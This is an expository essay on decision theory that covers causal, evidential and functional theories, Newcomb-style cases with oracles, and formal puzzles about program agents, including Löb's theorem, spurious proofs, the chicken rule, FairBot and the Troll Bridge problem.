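Since B was 0, you won nothing. If we change B to 1, H stays at 1 because your bet doesn't influence the coin, and W becomes 1. So you would have won a dollar.

Anyone can write down a model in which the result of an election depends on whether somebody cut his toenails, so Gallow sets conditions for a model to be correct. One is that its equations must still hold when we vary the circumstances slightly. Another is that every combination of values must be possible, which prevents us from treating two overlapping facts as if one caused the other.

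A model can correctly include your choice of bet and whether anything breaks a law. Your choice doesn't influence whether anything breaks a law, so nothing would have broken one if you had chosen differently. Another model can correctly include your choice and how the universe began, and the beginning would also have been the same if you had chosen differently. But no correct model can include all three, because a different choice is impossible given the same beginning and no broken laws. Both claims about what would have happened are therefore true, but we can't combine them to derive a contradiction. Causal decision theory then recommends bet A in both of Ahmed's cases.

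The drawback is that Gallow's theory doesn't settle whether, if you had chosen differently, either the universe would have begun differently or something would have broken a law. Many people would say this is obviously true. The omission matters if the bets are on the combined claim that the universe began in state c *and* nothing ever breaks a law. Gallow says it isn't clear which bet you should take in that case.

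He defends this by arguing that you might control a combination of facts without controlling either of them separately. Thomas McKay and David Johnson give the example of a coin that you could have flipped but didn't. You couldn't have made sure that it landed heads, or that it landed tails, but you could have made sure that it landed one way or the other by flipping it. If the same is true of the laws and the past, one step in the consequence argument fails, and causal decision theory will recommend the better bet once we know what would have happened. That may answer the objection that the theory gives bad advice in this case, but it still gives no advice to the person with the two betting slips.

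Holding the past fixed can also lead to a sure loss. Suppose the payoffs depend on which bet the past has determined that you will take:

| | The past determined that you take blue | The past determined that you take red |
|---|---|---|
| Take blue | Win $5 | Lose $10 |
| Take red | Win $10 | Lose $5 |

If the past would have been the same whatever you did, red is $5 better in each column, so causal decision theory recommends it. But in a deterministic world, everyone who takes red loses $5, and everyone who takes blue wins $5. Dorr's view, on which the past would have been different if you had chosen differently, did badly with bets A and B but recommends blue here, because the column changes with the choice. This is Newcomb's problem with the past as a perfect predictor. Causal decision theorists can defend red as they defend two-boxing, by saying that someone who took red would have lost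 $10 if she had taken blue.

### News from the future

In the cases so far, the agent knows about the past. She might instead learn about the future, for example from an oracle whose reports are caused by the events they describe. Lewis thought such cases were much harder for decision theory than Newcomb's problem. Gallow argues in *Decision and foreknowledge* that they raise no new problem for causal decision theory.

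Suppose a bet costs $50 and pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads, so you would gain $100 or lose $50. The oracle tells you that the coin will land tails. If we score the bet using the coin's chances, we get

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−50) = 25

and the theory tells you to take a bet that you know you will lose. Gallow thinks that the mistake is to use the chances. Your bet doesn't influence the coin, so we should hold fixed how it actually lands. You know that it lands tails, so betting scores −50 and you should decline. This differs from Lewis's version of causal decision theory, which uses the chances. So Gallow's claim is that foreknowledge raises no new problem for causal decision theory properly stated.

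Other cases with oracles resemble Newcomb's problem. In one, you and your sister each have a wrapped gift on Christmas Eve. One gift contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. You have a sticker, and an oracle says that whichever gift you put it on contains the toy. According to Christopher Hitchcock's decision theory, you should put the sticker on your own gift. Gallow replies that a sticker can't change what is in the gifts. If your sister paid $90 to put the sticker on her gift, and you could see inside both, you would think she was wasting her money whatever you saw.

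In a third group of cases, the choice does influence the event that the oracle has foreseen. A pauper is about to go into battle. His chance of surviving is 90% if he buys armour and 10% if he doesn't, but armour would cost him his life savings. The oracle tells him that he will survive. Say that his life is worth 10 to him and his savings 1. If p is his credence that he will buy the armour, the causal scores are

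buying: 10p + 9(1 − p) = 9 + p

not buying: 2p + 11(1 − p) = 11 − 9p

If he actually buys the armour, going without it would have been worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2. Buying scores higher if p is above 0.2, and not buying scores higher if p is below 0.2. So this is a self-reinforcing decision, like the one with the $100 and $60 boxes. Gallow thinks this dependence on what the agent expects to do is a fault in causal decision theory, but an old one that isn't specific to oracles.

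The oracle said only that the pauper *will* survive, not that he will survive whatever he does. If he buys the armour, it may be the reason he survives, so the prediction does not show that the armour would be a waste of money.

In Reuben Stern's decision theory, an agent holds foreknowledge fixed when she compares her options. In one of his examples, smoking causes cancer by blackening the lungs, and an oracle says that your lungs will blacken. Stern recommends smoking, because the damage will happen either way. Gallow answers that if only smoking blackens lungs, then smoking is what will make the prophecy true, and not smoking would be strong evidence that it was false. In a simpler case of Gallow's, you can have $1 or $100, and the oracle says that you will be $100 richer in ten minutes. If you hold that fixed while imagining that you take the $1, the two options look equally good. This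 seems a strong argument against holding news about the future fixed when your own choice makes the news true.

### What changes in Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, the disagreement is about what else changes when the agent imagines switching from one box to two. The table compares four answers, where q is her credence that the opaque box is full:

| Approach | What changes along with the act | One box | Two boxes |
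|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Only what the act causes | $1,000,000 × q | $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 |
| Evidential | Her evidence about the prediction | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Functional | Everything that depends on her decision procedure, including the prediction | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Contingent free choice, with a perfect predictor | The prediction | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The last row comes from *Contingent free choice* (Fourny 2019), a paper about whether physicists' freedom to choose their measurements rules out a more predictive successor to quantum theory. Fourny distinguishes *independent free choice*, which requires that the past would have been the same whatever the agent chose, from *contingent free choice*, which requires only that she chooses differently in some possible world, where the past may also be different. If we also assume that the predictor is right in every possible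 world, then if the agent had taken both boxes, he would have predicted it and the opaque box would have been empty. This doesn't mean that her choice causes anything in the past.

Fourny concludes that one-boxers and two-boxers are equally rational but start from different assumptions. That describes the disagreement well, but the agent can't learn from it which assumption is true of the predictor she faces. In Fourny's version, the predictor has been right in all of a thousand games. His record covers only the choices people actually made, so it fits both the assumption that he would have been right if they had chosen differently and the assumption that he would have been wrong.

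The assumption also changes the results of games. Peter, a baker, can give Mary a loaf, and she can then pay for it or not:

| | Peter gets | Mary gets |
|---|---|---|
| No loaf | 0 | 0 |
| Loaf, and Mary pays | 1 | 1 |
| Loaf, and Mary doesn't pay | −1 | 2 |

With independent free choice, Mary would keep her money once she had the loaf, so Peter, foreseeing this, gives her nothing. With contingent free choice and perfect prediction, "Mary doesn't pay" can't be the correct forecast, because Peter would respond to it by keeping the loaf. Fourny therefore rules out that outcome, so Peter gives her the loaf and she pays. This exchange is a fixed point because both players still go through with it when they know it in advance.

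### Supposing that a decision procedure gives a different answer

Yudkowsky and Soares defend a third theory, functional decision theory. Under this theory, an agent should ask which output of her decision procedure would have the best results. They compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both working out 6288 + 1048. If one displays 7336, the other will too, although neither influences the other. Similarly, a good predictor has a model of the agent's decision procedure, so when she imagines the procedure giving a different answer, she should also imagine his prediction changing.

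This explains why she doesn't change her mind at the last moment and take both boxes for the extra $1,000, even though she has settled on one box by then and is 99% confident that it is full. When she imagines taking both, she imagines that her procedure recommended both, and in that case the opaque box would probably have been empty.

Functional and evidential decision theory give the same scores here, but they come apart when a correlation has nothing to do with anyone's reasoning. Suppose a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also usually gives them a fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. The cancer rate is 99% with the lesion and 1% without it. Suppose also that her credence that she has the lesion is 0.9 if she smokes and 0.1 if she doesn't. Her chance of avoiding cancer is then 0.108 given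 that she smokes and 0.892 given that she doesn't, and the evidential scores are

smoking: 0.108 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 109,000

not smoking: 0.892 × 1,000,000 = 892,000

Evidential decision theory therefore recommends not smoking, unless the tickle defence removes the correlation. Functional decision theory, like causal decision theory, recommends that she smoke, because the lesion contains no model of her reasoning and would be there whatever her decision procedure recommended.

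Functional decision theory also differs from both rivals in a case from Derek Parfit. A driver finds you dying in the desert and offers you a lift if you will pay her $1,000 in town. She can't enforce the agreement, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend not paying once you have arrived. If you follow either theory and know this, you can't honestly promise to pay, so she will probably leave you there. Functional decision theory recommends paying, so you will probably get the lift. Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for the theory is that agents who follow it get better results.

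The theory, however, requires us to suppose something logically impossible. If a decision procedure recommends one box when given certain information, it does so as a matter of logic. Supposing that the same procedure recommends two boxes on the same information is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336. Lewis's miracles and Dorr's different past don't help, because neither breaking a law of nature nor changing the past would change the sum. There is no possible world where the procedure recommends two boxes on that information, so we can't work out what would happen if it did by considering such a world.

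The agent can't avoid this by asking what would happen if she used a *different* procedure, because the predictor examined the one she actually uses. To make his prediction change, she would have to suppose that her actual procedure behaved like the other one, which is the same impossible supposition.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of how to reason from impossible suppositions, and call this the main drawback of functional decision theory compared with causal decision theory. They don't know how to define an operation that takes a logical claim and works out what the world would be like if the claim were true, so they assume that the agent already has a graph showing what depends on the output of her decision procedure. They say that finding such a graph from observation and experiment is perhaps the theory's largest open problem, and that it may not be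 possible within the usual framework for causal graphs.

This gap is serious because the agent takes one box if the graph has an arrow from the procedure to the prediction, and two if it doesn't. We can't use Gallow's test for causal models to decide whether to draw the arrow, because the test requires every combination of values to be possible, and the procedure has only one possible output.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the difficulty is technical, not philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. But nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture, so supposing it false doesn't contradict anything a mathematician knows. An agent can rely on the same kind of ignorance only until it works out what its own procedure will recommend.

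## Agents that can prove facts about their own choice

Suppose the agent at the table with the two bills is a computer program that has a copy of its own code. With enough time, it can work out which bill it will take, much as it can work out 6288 + 1048. It still has to compare the two bills, even though its code makes it logically impossible to take one of them. Some simple programs take the five without making any mistakes in their proofs.

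### The agent, the universe and the proofs

In the formal version of the problem, the agent and the world are both programs. The agent outputs 5 or 10, depending on which bill it takes. The world program, which Demski and Garrabrant call the universe, outputs the number of dollars the agent gets. Each program can refer to its own code and to the other's through *quining*, a standard programming technique that lets a program reconstruct its own text.

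The agent reasons in a *formal system*, which is a set of axioms with exact rules for deriving theorems. A common choice is Peano arithmetic, a system for reasoning about whole numbers. Since we can encode programs and proofs as numbers, Peano arithmetic can also prove things about what a program outputs and which sentences have proofs. We assume that it is *sound*, meaning that everything it proves is true.

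In such a system, "if X, then Y", written X → Y, is false only when X is true and Y is false. It is therefore true whenever X is false, so "If Paris is in Italy, then pigs can fly" counts as true.

Here are the two programs, with A for the agent and U for the universe:

```
A():
    search for a proof of any sentence of the form
        "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
        where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10
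    if the search finds one with x > y:
        return 5
    otherwise:
        return 10

U():
    if A() = 10: return 10
    if A() = 5:  return 5
```

The agent takes the five if it can prove that the five pays more, and otherwise takes the ten. Demski and Garrabrant explain that if the agent searches long enough for a proof, it always takes the five, even though we would expect the search to fail because the ten pays more.

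### Löb's theorem

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to Peano arithmetic and to systems that extend it. If such a system proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P. With □P standing for "P is provable", the theorem is

if the system proves □P → P, then it proves P

This is surprising, because "if P is provable, then P" sounds like a harmless expression of trust in the system. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates it with the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture that nobody has proved or refuted. Suppose arithmetic could prove the statement "if arithmetic proves the Riemann Hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true." By Löb's theorem, arithmetic could then prove the Riemann Hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis is false.

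Löb's theorem also means that some sentences behave like self-fulfilling predictions. If the system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then it can prove P.

### The spurious proof

Let P be the sentence "If the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0." The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. Then the agent's search finds a proof of P, or finds some other proof that favours the five before it gets to P.
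3. In both cases, the agent takes the five.
4. The universe pays 5 for the five, so the first half of P is true.
5. The agent doesn't take the ten, so "if it takes the ten, it gets 0" is true as well.
6. So P is true.
7. Steps 1 to 6 rely only on the code of the two programs, so the formal system can carry them out. It therefore proves "if P is provable, then P".
8. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.

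P, which was only supposed in step 1, is a theorem by step 8. So the agent must take the five, because if it took the ten and got 10, P would be false. Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*.

Step 2 assumes that the agent searches for long enough. If the search stops before it reaches any proof that favours the five, the agent takes the ten by default. A limit on the search also makes Löb's original theorem inapplicable, since P might have a proof that is too long for the agent to find. Critch proved a version for limited searches. Suppose the agent examines proofs of up to k characters, and the system can prove, for every k, that P is true if it has a proof within the limit. Then P is provable for every k above some threshold. So an agent with a low limit gets $10, and an agent with a high enough limit gets $5.

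### A true sentence that is no guide to choice

The agent in this example has proved nothing false. Its mistake is to treat a true conditional as if it described what would happen:

| Sentence | Is it true? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| If the agent takes the five, it gets 5 | Yes | It takes the five and gets 5 |
| If the agent takes the ten, it gets 0 | Yes | It doesn't take the ten |
| If the agent takes the ten, it gets 10 | Yes | It doesn't take the ten, and the universe pays 10 for it anyway |
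| If the agent *took* the ten, it *would* get 0 | No | The universe pays 10 for the ten |

To choose well, the agent needs a claim like the one in the last row, but it searches for claims like those in the rows above. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, says that a conditional that is true only because the agent won't do the act is irrelevant to the decision, since no connection between the act and the payoff makes it true. (UDT is updateless decision theory, a close relative of functional decision theory.) The low value the agent assigns to the ten is a *spurious counterfactual*, a false conclusion about an untaken option that the agent draws from facts about which option it will take.

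The informal argument for taking the five was that I always take the larger sum, so if I take the five, it must be the larger sum. That argument overvalues the five, whereas the program values the five correctly and undervalues the ten. The informal argument also relies on the agent's belief that it chooses well, and its conclusion about the bills is false, so the agent would find the mistake by looking at them again. The program doesn't assume that it chooses well, and everything it has proved about the bills is true. Demski and Garrabrant point out that learning more or thinking for longer won't correct the program's mistake.

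The LessWrong wiki entry gives another version, in which the agent reasons that it will never take the five because the ten is worth more. "I take the five" is therefore false, and a false statement implies anything, including that taking the five brings a fortune. So the agent takes the five after proving that it won't, which can't happen if its proof system is sound. The spurious proof is more worrying because it can arise in a sound system if the agent searches long enough.

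### Changing the search

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly. Their agent takes the ten only if it finds no proof that favours the five, so a proof can never lead it to the ten. A fairer agent would try to prove a value for each act and take the one with the higher value.

Benson-Tilsen analyses such an agent. It has an *oracle* that tells it whether any given sentence is provable, so its search has no time limit. For each act, it goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. Suppose that it tries 5 first for the five-dollar bill and 0 first for the ten:

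1. Suppose it is provable that the agent won't take the ten.
2. Then "if it takes the ten, it gets 0" is also provable. The agent checks this sentence first, so it records 0 for the ten.
3. It records 5 for the five.
4. So it takes the five, and doesn't take the ten.

By Löb's theorem, the supposition in step 1 is provable, and the agent takes the five. If it had tried the value 10 first for taking the ten, it would have recorded 10 and taken the ten. The argument works only because the system can prove facts about the order of the agent's search. One remedy that Benson-Tilsen discusses is the *chicken rule*, under which the agent immediately takes any act that it proves it won't take.

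Searching for short proofs first works with the two bills, because it takes only a few steps to prove that the five pays 5 and the ten pays 10. It stops working when the universe is harder to predict. Vladimir Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes a universe that has to finish a long calculation before it pays for the better act. A genuine proof of that act's value has to follow the whole calculation, but a spurious proof can skip it, because the agent never takes the act, and so may be much shorter. If the calculation ended in a payoff of 0 instead of 10, the agent might make the right choice because of a spurious proof.

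Checking the proof doesn't help either. In Slepnev's main example, a separate program gives the agent a proof that some act is best, and the agent does the act only if the proof is valid. Slepnev describes one such program that uses Löb's theorem to find a valid proof that the worse act is best, so the agent gets 5 instead of 10 even if it checks every line.

A short proof can also mislead in a world with no long calculation. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent choosing between act 1 and act 2. Act 2 pays 5. Act 1 pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent (never proves a contradiction) and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes act 1 only if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that act 1 pays 10. If arithmetic is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians think, act 1 would pay 10. But a proof of that payoff would also prove that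 arithmetic is consistent, and Kurt Gödel showed that a system of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. This gives a fairly short proof that if the agent takes act 1, it gets 0.

### Adding uncertainty

A real machine can't be completely sure what situation it is in, so we might hope that a little doubt would break the proof. Suppose the agent is 95% confident that it faces the two bills as described, and thinks there is a 5% chance that both are worthless. Demski and Garrabrant note that the usual problem can arise within the 95%. If the agent proves that the ten pays 0 there, its scores are

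taking the five: 0.95 × 5 = 4.75

taking the ten: 0.95 × 0 = 0

and it takes the five. The correct score for the ten is 9.50.

Even an agent that is uncertain about its own act can score its options badly. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path. It would take the right path only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and then it would be insane. Suppose the left path is worth 5, the right path is worth 10, and being insane subtracts 100. The evidential score for the right path is 10 − 100 = −90. This score is well defined because the agent gives the right path a small positive probability, but it counts the insanity against the right path, even though going right wouldn't cause it. If the agent goes left *because* of this score, it may never find out that the right path is better. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) add in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*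 that such an agent would pay a large sum to have itself reset if it learned that it was about to take the best act. Forcing the agent to try each act occasionally would at least give it some evidence about the right path.

### Impossible suppositions as graphs

A more ambitious repair is to explain what it means to suppose that a program outputs something it doesn't. A supposition that contradicts logic is called a *counterpossible*, and some counterpossibles seem to make sense. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives an example from computer science. Most experts believe that certain problems have no fast solution. If these problems had one, the encryption that protects the internet would fail. This claim seems right, and it would still seem right if somebody proved that no fast solution exists. Ordinary logic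 can't explain why, because in it a false supposition implies everything.

Both of their attempts are about a game between two copies of the same program, each knowing that the other is a copy. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. As with the two prisoners who could confess or stay silent, causal decision theory recommends defection. But the copies can't act differently from each other, so a program that defects gets 1 when it could have had 2.

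One attempt uses a causal graph with an extra node for the output of the program that both players run, and arrows from this node to both players' actions. If we set the node to "cooperate", both players cooperate and get 2 each, whereas setting it to "defect" gets them 1 each, so the program should cooperate.

Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has a graph like this. Soares and Fallenstein explain why it is hard to construct. A detailed description of the world would mention transistors, not algorithms. The agent would therefore have to recognise when two pieces of hardware were running the same algorithm, even if the programs were written in different languages or somebody had disguised one of them.

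Finding exact copies wouldn't be enough. Suppose the opponent does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite 20% of the time. The agent's expected payoffs should then be

cooperating: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6

defecting: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

The graph gives these numbers only if it shows that the opponent's act depends partly on the agent's program and partly on chance. It is even less clear how to treat an opponent whose program never mentions the agent's but is correlated with it, perhaps because it contains a rough model of how the agent thinks. Soares and Fallenstein say we would need a better idea of how changing one logical fact can affect another.

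### Impossible suppositions as proofs

Their other attempt, which doesn't need a graph, treats the whole environment as a program and uses what we can prove about its output if the agent takes each act. The procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks each act in turn to see whether "if the agent takes this act, this outcome results" is provable, and it chooses the first act that passes.

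In the game between copies, the procedure starts with the payoff of 3. There is no proof that cooperating leads to 3, or that defecting does, since if it defected, the other copy would too. It moves on to 2, finds a proof that cooperating leads to 2, and recommends cooperation. The procedure doesn't need to be given the other copy's location, because the proof establishes it.

However, the procedure can go wrong when we apply it to a different program. Suppose a program can output High, Medium or Low, with payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and its code says "output Low". The program provably doesn't output Medium, so "if it outputs Medium, the payoff is 3" is also provable. If the procedure checks Medium before High, it names Medium as the best act.

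This can't happen when an agent uses the procedure to make its own choice. If the agent could prove that it won't take some act, it could also prove that the act leads to the best outcome. The procedure would then choose an act that provably leads to the best outcome, and since the system is sound, the agent would get that outcome. If the agent can't rule out any of its acts, no conditional is provable merely because it has ruled one out. With the two bills, the agent first looks for an act that leads to $10. It can't prove that taking the five does, because it would then take the five and get only $5. It therefore takes the ten.

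Soares and Fallenstein are still troubled by the program that always outputs Low. They ask what it would mean for such a program to "choose" High, and whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it is an agent. If an option is something a planner considers in its search, as Yudkowsky suggested, then neither the program nor the rock has options, because neither compares anything. That answer may be right, but it doesn't follow from the proof procedure.

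Another limit is that no computer can determine, for every sentence, whether it is provable. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define a good choice rather than give a practical method. The procedure also needs a proof of what each act leads to, which it can't have if the outcome depends on chance. We could replace the proofs with conditional expectations, but that would again mean dividing by zero for acts the agent is certain not to take.

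Being good at prediction can even be a disadvantage. Soares and Fallenstein describe Slepnev's game, in which a human and an agent using the procedure each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor, so he writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, because any higher number would get it nothing.

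### Putting a different program in the agent's place

A later proposal avoids impossible suppositions. The agent treats the universe as a program with a blank where the agent goes. It fills the blank with a copy of itself altered to take the five, and proves what the payoff would be. Then it does the same with a copy altered to take the ten. The payoffs are 5 and 10, so the agent takes the ten. No proof can be spurious, because a program written to take the ten does take it. Benson-Tilsen had already noted that substituting other programs would give correct values when the payoff depends only on what the agent does.

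Demski and Garrabrant object that this assumes the answer. They argue that once we can put a different agent into the problem, we have already divided the universe into the agent and everything else, which is most of the difficulty. Whoever sets up the toy problem knows where the agent goes, but an agent that is part of the world would have to find that place itself. In the game between copies, the agent's program runs in two places. If the agent imagines a different program in only one of them, it will defect, as causal decision theory recommends, because it treats the other copy's act as fixed. If it imagines the change in both, it will cooperate, but first it has to recognise the copy, which was the problem with the graphs.

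So the proposal is a sensible way to build a machine if its designers know exactly how it affects the world, but it doesn't explain how an agent could discover this for itself. Similarly, Benson-Tilsen chose not to use substitution because he wanted to understand agents that can use logic to recognise their own copies.

Demski and Garrabrant observe that people do not have this trouble with the two bills. Someone who is sure she will take the ten may think, "I'd have to be blind to take the five." This is a strange conclusion about the five, but it is harmless because she still takes the ten. The program goes wrong because its strange conclusion is about the ten, which is the better option.

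### Programs that cooperate by proof

Löb's theorem can also lead to a better result. Suppose two programs, not necessarily copies of each other, play the cooperation game with the same payoffs, and each can read the other's code before it acts. A program could cooperate only with programs whose code is identical to its own, and two such programs would get 2 each. But Critch points out that they would defect against each other if somebody added an irrelevant comment to the code of one. Running the other program to see what it does won't work either, because each would have to run the other running it, and so on forever.

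*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. If the formal system FairBot uses for its proofs is sound, it cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it, so no opponent can exploit it.

But what happens when FairBot plays against another FairBot? Each seems to be waiting for the other, so we might expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch says that of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he has seen try this question without a hint, every one got it wrong at first, including him. The programs cooperate. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates":

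1. If A is provable, the second FairBot finds a proof and cooperates, so B is true.
2. If B is provable, the first FairBot finds a proof and cooperates, so A is true.
3. If "A and B" is provable, then A is provable and B is provable, so "A and B" is true.
4. The system can prove step 3, so by Löb's theorem it proves "A and B".

Slepnev first found this result. The two programs don't need to have the same code or even use the same formal system, as long as their systems have enough in common. With Critch's version of the theorem, the result also holds for programs that stop searching after some large number of steps. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the same argument to show that two FairBots are in equilibrium. Neither player could do better by submitting a different program, because a program that defects against FairBot gets at most 1.

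The argument has the same form as the one that led the agent to take the five. In both cases, a proof would make its conclusion true, so the proof exists. But the programs use their proofs differently. FairBot has to establish what its opponent actually does, and its proof does that. The agent with the two bills had to work out what would happen if it took the bill it doesn't take, and its proof didn't help with that.

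Löb's theorem can be used to prove mutual defection as well as mutual cooperation. Barasz and colleagues remark that mutual defection seems just as consistent as mutual cooperation, and that FairBots cooperate with each other because they search for a proof of cooperation. By the same argument, two programs that defect if they can prove the other defects, and otherwise cooperate, would both defect.

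FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, and gets 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would *defect* against a program that always defects. For this second proof, it uses Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It needs the axiom because FairBot defects only if Peano arithmetic has no proof that its opponent cooperates, and an inconsistent system would prove everything. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and defects against programs that always cooperate.

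No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent, because an opponent can punish or reward any feature of a program's code. Barasz and colleagues also say that their results don't yet show that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a game like this. Their programs exchange code with perfect reliability, and the searches for proofs might take impossibly long.

An agent can do worse against PrudentBot if it evaluates each option by replacing itself with a program that always takes that option. PrudentBot defects both against a program that always cooperates and against one that always defects, so the agent scores cooperation at 0 and defection at 1. It therefore defects and gets 1, while a second PrudentBot in its place would have cooperated and got 2.

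## Preventing an agent from proving its choice, and the Troll Bridge problem

An agent can avoid spurious proofs by imagining simpler programs in its place, but it then ignores what other programs can infer from its code. The chicken rule keeps the agent's own code in the problem and makes the agent immediately take any option it proves it won't take.

### How the rule works

Vladimir Nesov worked out the rule in 2011, in the form "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity." Slepnev published it the same year in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. His agent can consult an oracle about what its formal system proves, and it follows three steps:

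1. If the system proves that the agent won't take some option, take that option.
2. Otherwise, find a provable payoff for each option. If some option has none, give up.
3. Take the option with the highest payoff.

Suppose the system proved that the agent won't take the ten-dollar bill. By step 1, the agent would take it, so the proof's conclusion would be false. A sound system never proves anything false, so no such proof exists. The same argument applies to the five. Since there are only two bills, the agent can't prove which one it will take either.

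Slepnev first wrote that a proof like this would make the system inconsistent, but a reader pointed out that he should have written "unsound". A consistent system never contradicts itself but may still prove falsehoods, so soundness is the stronger assumption.

The spurious proof depended on the agent taking the five if it provably won't take the ten. With the rule, the agent would take the ten in that case, so the argument fails at the start.

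The agent can't prove a false payoff for the ten in any other way. It can prove from the universe's code that taking the ten pays 10. If it could also prove that taking the ten pays 0, it could combine the two results to prove that it doesn't take the ten, and we have just seen that no such proof exists. So it finds that the five pays 5 and the ten pays 10, and takes the ten.

Slepnev's own example was Newcomb's problem, with a predictor that runs the agent's program. The agent can prove from the code that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000, so it takes one box.

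We have now proved that the agent takes the ten, but the agent can't prove this itself, because our proof assumed that the formal system is sound and the system can't prove its own soundness. Slepnev writes that determinism is "just out of the formal system's reach".

### What it means to keep an option open

The rule keeps every option open in a formal sense. For each option, we can add the sentence "the agent takes this option" to the system's axioms without producing a contradiction. Nesov pointed out that each option therefore has a consistent theory of what follows from it, even though the agent will take only one option.

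Kapitan's hiker saw both paths as open because he happened to have no belief about which he would take. A rule guarantees that Slepnev's agent has no proof of which option it will take, though the agent could still be 99.9% confident that it will take the ten. This guarantee is close to the weak form of the exclusion thesis, with proof in place of certainty.

However, the theory for a rejected option may be strange. If we add "the agent takes the five" to the axioms, the agent's code allows only two explanations for that choice. Either the agent proved that it wouldn't take one of the bills, or it proved a wrong payoff that made the five look better. In both cases it proved something false, so the theory implies that the agent's logic is faulty. This does no harm with the two bills, because the five pays 5 either way, but it would matter if the payoff depended on the agent's logic.

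### Objections to the rule

Benson-Tilsen raises several concerns about the rule. The agent seems to be sabotaging its self-knowledge. It isn't clear that an agent able to edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule also doesn't carry over neatly to agents that use probabilities. The obvious version is to take any act to which the agent assigns probability zero, but in one framework this may only raise the probability to an infinitesimal, a number above zero but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction.

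But he also proves that agents like his, which record the first payoff they can prove for each act, need the chicken rule. Trying 0 first for the ten led such an agent to take the five, and a higher first guess may still be too low. Suppose the agent tries 8 first for act A, which pays 100, and 20 first for act B, which pays 9. If it provably won't take A, it records 8 for A and either 9 or 20 for B, so it takes B. By Löb's theorem, as before, it does take B, and gets 9 when it could have had 100. The agent is safe in every universe of this kind only if the first payoff it tries for each act is at least as high as any possible payoff. If it tries infinity first, a proof that it won't take A would make it record infinity for A and therefore take A, which amounts to following the chicken rule.

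So the rule is ugly, but for these agents every alternative is worse in some universe. The result doesn't cover universes where the outcome depends on anything besides the agent's act, such as how the agent reached its decision.

### The troll

Sam Eisenstat found a problem of that kind, and Abram Demski set it out in *Troll Bridge*. An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow the bridge up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, and otherwise leaves it alone. In the first version, the dumb reason is that the agent's logic, Peano arithmetic, is inconsistent:

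| | Arithmetic is consistent | Arithmetic is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | +10 | −10 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 |

The agent looks for provable payoffs and takes the act with the highest one. It has no separate chicken rule and doesn't need one. If it proved that it won't cross, it could also prove that crossing has a payoff of 10, and it would then cross.

Let P be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The agent can reason as follows:

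1. Suppose P is provable, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. According to its code, it crosses only if it has proved that crossing pays 10 or 0.
3. So arithmetic proves two different payoffs for crossing, and therefore proves that the agent doesn't cross.
4. But the agent's search succeeded, and arithmetic can verify that. So it also proves that the agent crosses.
5. Arithmetic is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
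6. So if P is provable, then P is true.
7. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.

The agent also proves that staying yields 0, so it stays. If arithmetic is consistent, as nearly everyone believes, it could have crossed safely and got 10.

Demski accepts this agent's choice to stay but objects to its reasons. The agent acts only on proofs, and it can't prove that the bridge is safe because it can't prove that its logic is consistent. But he thinks it should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, and instead it is certain that the bridge would blow up. It also reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

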